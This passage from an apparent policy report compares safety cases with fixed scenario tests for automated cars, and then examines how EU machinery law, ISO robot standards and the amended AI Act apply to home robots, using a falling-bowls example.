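The UN drafters chose to rely more on safety cases, audits of the manufacturer and monitoring in service than on strict pass marks, as Japan's representative told the Forum in March. The main argument is that an ADS will meet far more situations than anyone can test. Manufacturers can also design cars to pass a published test. A car tuned to brake for a dummy that emerges from behind parked cars at 5 km/h might be no better at braking for a child on a scooter. AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, also prefers performance-based requirements to detailed prescriptions.

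The Alliance replies that a comparison with a competent and careful driver has no agreed baseline and no method of measurement. It wants acceptance criteria for defined scenarios. It also argues that auditing a company's processes does not guarantee a minimum level of safety, because the result depends on the auditor's judgement. Its members have a commercial interest in clear limits and light paperwork, but the point about measurement is still valid.

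Consumer Reports makes the same point about measurement. It supports safety cases in principle, but warns that they could become a "documentation exercise" without independent assessment, and it also wants enforceable standards. In its December 2024 survey of 2,130 American adults, 79% supported a "vision test" to check that automated cars detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human would. Public support does not show that such a test would work, and a vision test alone would not cover someone who is out of view. In its comments on draft EU rules, the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, also asked for a set test of what a car does at the limits of its operational design domain. It wanted acceptance criteria stricter than today's level of safety as well.

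The draft UN guidance treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. They may use a reference driver model or compare behaviour in some other way, and the guidance does not favour any approach. This choice would decide the result in Santa Monica, where the car does better than a reference driver who starts at the car's own speed but worse than one who has already slowed down enough for the school.

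A fixed pass mark would remove that choice. An authority could require, for example, that when a car has 1.5 metres of clearance and a child runs at 3 m/s, the car never hits the child at more than 10 km/h. The car would have to set its own approach speed, which the Euro NCAP test does not allow. Supporters of safety cases could fairly object that one limit would be too strict for an empty industrial road, too lax for a school street, or irrelevant to a hazard the test leaves out. Varying the obstacle, the clearance and the child's speed without telling the manufacturer in advance would make the test harder to design for.

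Unannounced test variations fit some legal systems better than others. An authority that approves vehicles can choose its own confirmatory tests. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they need to know the test in advance and be able to repeat it. Regulators there could publish the full range of speeds, clearances and obstacles, then choose any combination within it when they check a car. The safety case would still have to cover situations outside that range, such as a child on a scooter or an open trench behind a row of cones.

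## Meeting the rules for robots

The rules for robots come from machinery safety, which has long protected people from machines that have no information about their surroundings. A fence can make a factory press safe even if the press cannot detect a hand. A home robot works without a fence and has to handle whatever objects its owner keeps at home.

### How machinery safety reduces risk

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets out the method. The manufacturer has to:

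1. define the machine's limits, including its intended use and any misuse that people can reasonably foresee;
2. list the hazards and the situations in which someone could meet them;
3. estimate each risk from the severity of the possible injury and its probability;
4. decide which risks need reducing;
5. remove the hazard by design if possible, then add protective measures such as guards, and only then warn users about the risk that remains.

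Many of these measures work without any understanding of the scene. If a fence keeps people beyond the reach of falling boxes, the robot can pull down a stack without hurting anyone. A sensor that stops the arm when somebody approaches only has to detect that a person is there. If people walk at 1.6 metres per second and the arm takes half a second to stop, the sensor has to detect them at least 0.8 metres before they reach the arm. Limits on force and speed reduce the injury if the arm does hit someone.

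Limits on the arm do much less to reduce the danger from falling objects, which get their energy from their height. A 600-gram bowl that falls 1.2 metres lands with about 7 joules of energy, while an arm with a moving mass of 5 kilograms has only 0.16 joules at 0.25 metres per second. Slowing the arm further, or stopping it once the bowl is falling, would not soften the landing.

### ISO 10218 and industrial robots

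The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot alone, which ISO's *Robotics* (2025) treats as an incomplete machine. According to ISO (2025), Part 2 covers the robot together with its gripper and other equipment, from installation to decommissioning.

The standard addresses dropped loads mainly as a failure to hold on. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, the standard now calls for a safety function for normal stops, such as at the end of a shift, and the robot should stop without unintentionally releasing its load. The contents list of Part 1 (ISO, 2025) also includes clauses on holding position and loss of power. The standard now includes guidance on grippers that ISO used to publish as a separate technical report.

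Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports that the new edition also includes ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people. The specification limits how much force and pressure a robot may apply when it touches a person.

The important change for validation is that the assessor has to judge the whole "robot application", which, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, includes the gripper, the intended use, the task program and the workpieces. IDEC, an automation supplier, adds that only an application, not a robot arm alone, can be approved as "collaborative". An arm that safely hands foam blocks to a worker therefore needs a new assessment before it hands over knives.

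This works well in a factory, where the engineer knows every workpiece and can test the largest and heaviest boxes on the line. A home robot may have to handle anything the family owns, in any arrangement. ISO 10218-1 excludes service robots and consumer products, although ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that designers can apply the series' safety principles to other robots.

### Service robots and robots that balance

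ISO 13482 covers service robots in personal and commercial use, including physical contact with people and the reliability of safety controls. The current edition dates from 2014, long before developers controlled robots with vision-language-action models. A revision reached the formal approval stage on 24 July 2025, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, and ISO still listed it as a final draft in June 2026.

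Unlike a fixed arm, a two-legged robot falls over if its motors stop. ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively, but it will apply only in industrial environments. According to the ISO proposal, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not apply in industry. Work began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, whose staff take part in the working group. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* shows that the text had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026, so experts could still change it substantially.

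The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to cut the energy supply to its motors after a normal stop. A two-legged robot carrying a pan of soup would then drop the pan and fall on top of it. The Regulation also allows an "operational stop" that keeps the power on, provided the machine monitors and maintains the stop. Emergency stops must not create additional risks. A designer might therefore have the robot crouch and put the pan down before the power goes off.

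ISO has also started writing common requirements for industrial and service robots, but the standard, ISO 25874 (*Robotics — Safety requirements*), is only a working draft.

### When an outside body has to assess a robot in Europe

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. For most machines, including most robots, the manufacturer assesses its own product. For a short list of categories, the assessment must involve a notified body, which is an independent assessor authorised by a member state.

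Two of these categories concern machine learning. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and the other covers machines with such systems built in. For a machine with a built-in system, the notified body has to assess only that system. The manufacturer can submit a sample design for examination, have its whole quality system approved, or have each unit verified.

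A safety function serves as a protective measure, and its failure could increase a risk. A network that stops the arm when it detects a hand clearly has a safety function. A network that decides which bowl to pick up probably does not, because its purpose is to complete the task, even though a bad choice can injure someone. This gives manufacturers an incentive to leave out learned safeguards, because adding one, such as a check for collapsing stacks, may require an outside assessment that they might otherwise avoid. They would still have to control the risk in some other way.

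The Regulation does not define "self-evolving" either. The term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, which would exclude a network whose training ended in the factory, or it could cover any behaviour that came from machine learning. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, includes a sheet on these two categories. IBF Solutions expects the European Commission to publish its guide to the Regulation in the last quarter of 2026. A manufacturer should consult the sheet and the guide before deciding that it can assess its own robot.

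Whether or not a notified body takes part, a robot with self-evolving behaviour that is designed to work with some autonomy must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must also record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep the data for a year. If the network that picks the bowl is not a safety system, the Regulation does not require the robot to record what that network estimated about the stack. An investigator might then be unable to tell whether the robot misread the stack or its grip slipped.

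A home robot may fall outside the Regulation. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them, and the recitals give washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. It is unclear whether a robot with an arm is a household appliance. The Serbian standards body ISS links the draft of ISO 13482 to the Machinery Regulation, which suggests at least some service robots will count as machinery.

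### The 2026 changes and the EU AI Act

Some machinery would have had to meet the high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, as well as the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed this. Only a few articles of the AI Act now apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational safety, concludes that in principle manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

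The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules, such as those on risk management, training data, accuracy, robustness and reporting serious incidents. A robustness requirement would be a natural place to demand tests in unfamiliar scenes. The Commission could write it as late as 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply, and until then manufacturers have only the general requirements to work from.

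The same amendment narrowed what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. According to the amendment's recitals, a system intended solely for automation or convenience has no safety function. A manufacturer who argues that fetching bowls is a convenience may still not succeed, because the amended definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers people.

### The United States

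The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation, and a manufacturer can generally sell a robot without government approval. Employers must legally protect workers from recognised hazards, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against dangerous household products, usually once they are on sale. Industry standards set more detailed requirements. Control Design reported that work was under way to adopt the new ISO 10218 as the American standard R15.06, but that standard covers only industrial robots.

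### A bowl under a stack

Suppose a home robot's owner asks for a blue bowl, which is at the bottom of a stack of four on a shelf 1.2 metres high. The robot pulls the bowl out, the other three slide off the shelf, and one hits a child's foot. If the Machinery Regulation applies to the robot, several requirements are relevant.

| Requirement | Does it cover the three falling bowls? |
|---|---|
| Assess all hazards | Yes, if the manufacturer thinks of objects that lose their support |
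| Take precautions against falling objects | Yes, whatever made them fall |
| Never let a held piece fall | Only the blue bowl, on a literal reading |
| Stay within the defined task and movement space | No, because fetching a bowl is the task |
| Prevent dangerous contact with moving parts | No, because the arm touches nobody |

The law therefore covers the hazard, and the manufacturer can reduce it without teaching the robot about support. The manufacturer could limit the robot to shelves 30 centimetres high, which would cut the energy of a falling bowl to a quarter, or make the robot wait until nobody is near. Telling owners in the manual to unstack their bowls first would be a poor substitute. The Regulation ranks warnings last among ways to reduce risk, and according to its recitals, consumers lack the knowledge and experience of professional users.

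Ordinary machine tests would not reveal the problem. An assessor could hang a weight from the gripper and cut the power, press the arm against a dummy hand and measure the force, and time how long the arm takes to stop. The robot could pass all three tests and still bring down the stack, because none of them involves one object resting on another.

None of the rules described here requires a test of whether a robot remembers an object that has gone out of sight or can tell what holds up an unfamiliar pile. Manufacturers should still check the test methods in the final text of ISO 13482, where such a test is most likely to appear. Research benchmarks such as SafeStage include tests of support, but passing them does not show that a robot complies with any of these rules.

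### Risk assessment or scene-based tests

The European Union relies on the manufacturer on the grounds that the manufacturer knows the design and production process best. As with cars, a general duty also covers causes of harm that a fixed test leaves out. Cost matters too, since about 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized. The duty can also become stricter as knowledge improves. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones exist, and to take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability. A harmonised standard is one that the EU has officially cited, so a product that follows it is presumed to comply. On Taylor Wessing's advice, a manufacturer would risk liability by ignoring SafeStage's finding that robots seldom dealt with objects resting on the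 target before moving it.

One argument for scene-based tests is that safety otherwise depends heavily on which hazards the manufacturer's engineers think of. If they list "gripper drops bowl" but not "bowl loses its support", and the company assesses its own product, nobody outside it may notice the omission before the robot goes on sale. A common test would at least try every manufacturer's robots on the same piles of objects and let buyers compare the results.

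The strongest reason for these tests is that the risk assessment requires an estimate of probability. Suppose a robot fetches ten items a day, and one in 20 has something resting on it. If the robot brings down the stack in 2% of those cases, objects will fall between three and four times a year in each home. If the rate is 0.1%, they will fall about once every five and a half years. A manufacturer cannot work out the rate from the arm's speed or the gripper's strength. It has to test the robot on piles the robot has not seen before, so a risk assessment that relies on the robot's judgement is incomplete without such a test.

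EU law already provides ways to require such a test. The Commission can ask for a harmonised standard that includes it, and can write its own technical specifications if no suitable standard is produced. It can also extend outside assessment to a new category of machinery that presents a serious risk, for example because methods of assessing the risk are still uncertain. Before doing so, it has to consider records of past accidents, which will be sparse for a new kind of robot.

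The test should include stacks that the robot can safely take a bowl from, and the assessor should score refusals separately from collapses, because a robot can avoid every collapse by refusing to touch any stack.
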